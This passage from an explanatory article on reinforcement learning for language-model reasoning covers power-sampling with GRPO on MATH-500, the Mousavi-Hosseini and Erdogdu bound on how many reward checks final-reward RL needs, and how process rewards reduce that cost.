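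They also trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct answer until it stopped giving it. RL on this copy failed with both rewards, although the copy learned to earn more partial credit. The reward that had worked earlier also relied on a list of intermediate results for that one problem, and such lists are rarely available for a large training set.

Sharpening could also help with the search where correct traces are more likely than wrong ones. The average variance in reward within a group is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is largest when half of the answers are right. Xiao and colleagues therefore chose an exponent for each training question that brought its success rate closest to one half, and used the power sampler to generate GRPO's answers. After 80 updates, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.6% on MATH-500, compared with 52.0% for ordinary GRPO, but training took 41% longer. At roughly equal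 training time, the lead was 2.2 points, or 11 questions. The method would usually not help with a question that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly, because the few trial answers at each exponent would all be wrong.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu work out how many reward checks this search takes. They make four main assumptions:

- The model is a softmax that is linear in fixed features, so training changes only the last layer.
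- Each prompt has exactly one correct response, consisting of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $k$.
- Some setting of the parameters scores every correct next token above all alternatives by a margin $\gamma$, given a correct start.
- The reward is 1 for the exact correct response and 0 for anything else.

Their updates have no penalty for leaving the base model. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\ell$, a variant of policy gradient (the family of RL algorithms that includes GRPO) can reduce the expected error on such prompts to $\varepsilon$ with about

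$$\frac{1/\ell+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The cost is manageable when $\ell$ is one in a thousand, but grows in proportion to $1/\ell$.

To reduce the error across all prompts, the algorithm must also learn the prompts on which the base model does worst. The relevant $\ell$ is then the likelihood quantile, a threshold that the base model's probability of the correct response exceeds on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. If the base model is no better than random guessing on more than that fraction, the number of checks can reach the order of $k^N$, exponential in the length of the response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm using only final rewards can avoid this in the worst case.

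They also show that better pretraining does not remove this limit. In the worst case, when there are too few labelled examples to bring the error down to about $\varepsilon$, every pretraining method leaves the likelihood quantile at $k^{-N}$ or lower. With substantially more examples, ordinary supervised training already reaches that error, so RL can add little.

A process reward, which checks the response after every token, reduces the worst-case dependence from exponential, $k^N$, to about $Nk$. Similarly, a combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits each may take $10^{20}$ tries if the only feedback is whether the lock opens, but 200 are enough if each dial clicks at the right digit.

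In a synthetic task with 128-token responses, the base model's likelihood was below $10^{-12}$ on 4 of 32 typical prompts. Training with final rewards improved none of the four, while training with process rewards raised their average likelihood. A comparison on MATH-500 is less informative. Qwen3-8B-Base and the post-trained Qwen3-8B each failed some problems in all 64 attempts, but 64 attempts are too few to show that the models could not solve them.

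Practical RLVR fits the assumption about rewards fairly well, since most checkers look only at the final answer and many recipes use no penalty. It fits the other assumptions less well. On a mathematics problem, the search depends on the total probability of all correct responses rather than the likelihood of one. Real training also changes the features, and practice on easier questions can make a harder one solvable, as in the experiments where models learned to combine skills. The exponential bound applies to tasks built to rule out such help.

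If a model produces a correct response with probability p, it needs about 1/p samples to get its first success. This applies much more widely, as long as nothing else raises p during training. Process rewards, which score intermediate steps, could reduce the number of samples, but the theory assumes that these rewards are always accurate. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may still not help complete the proof.
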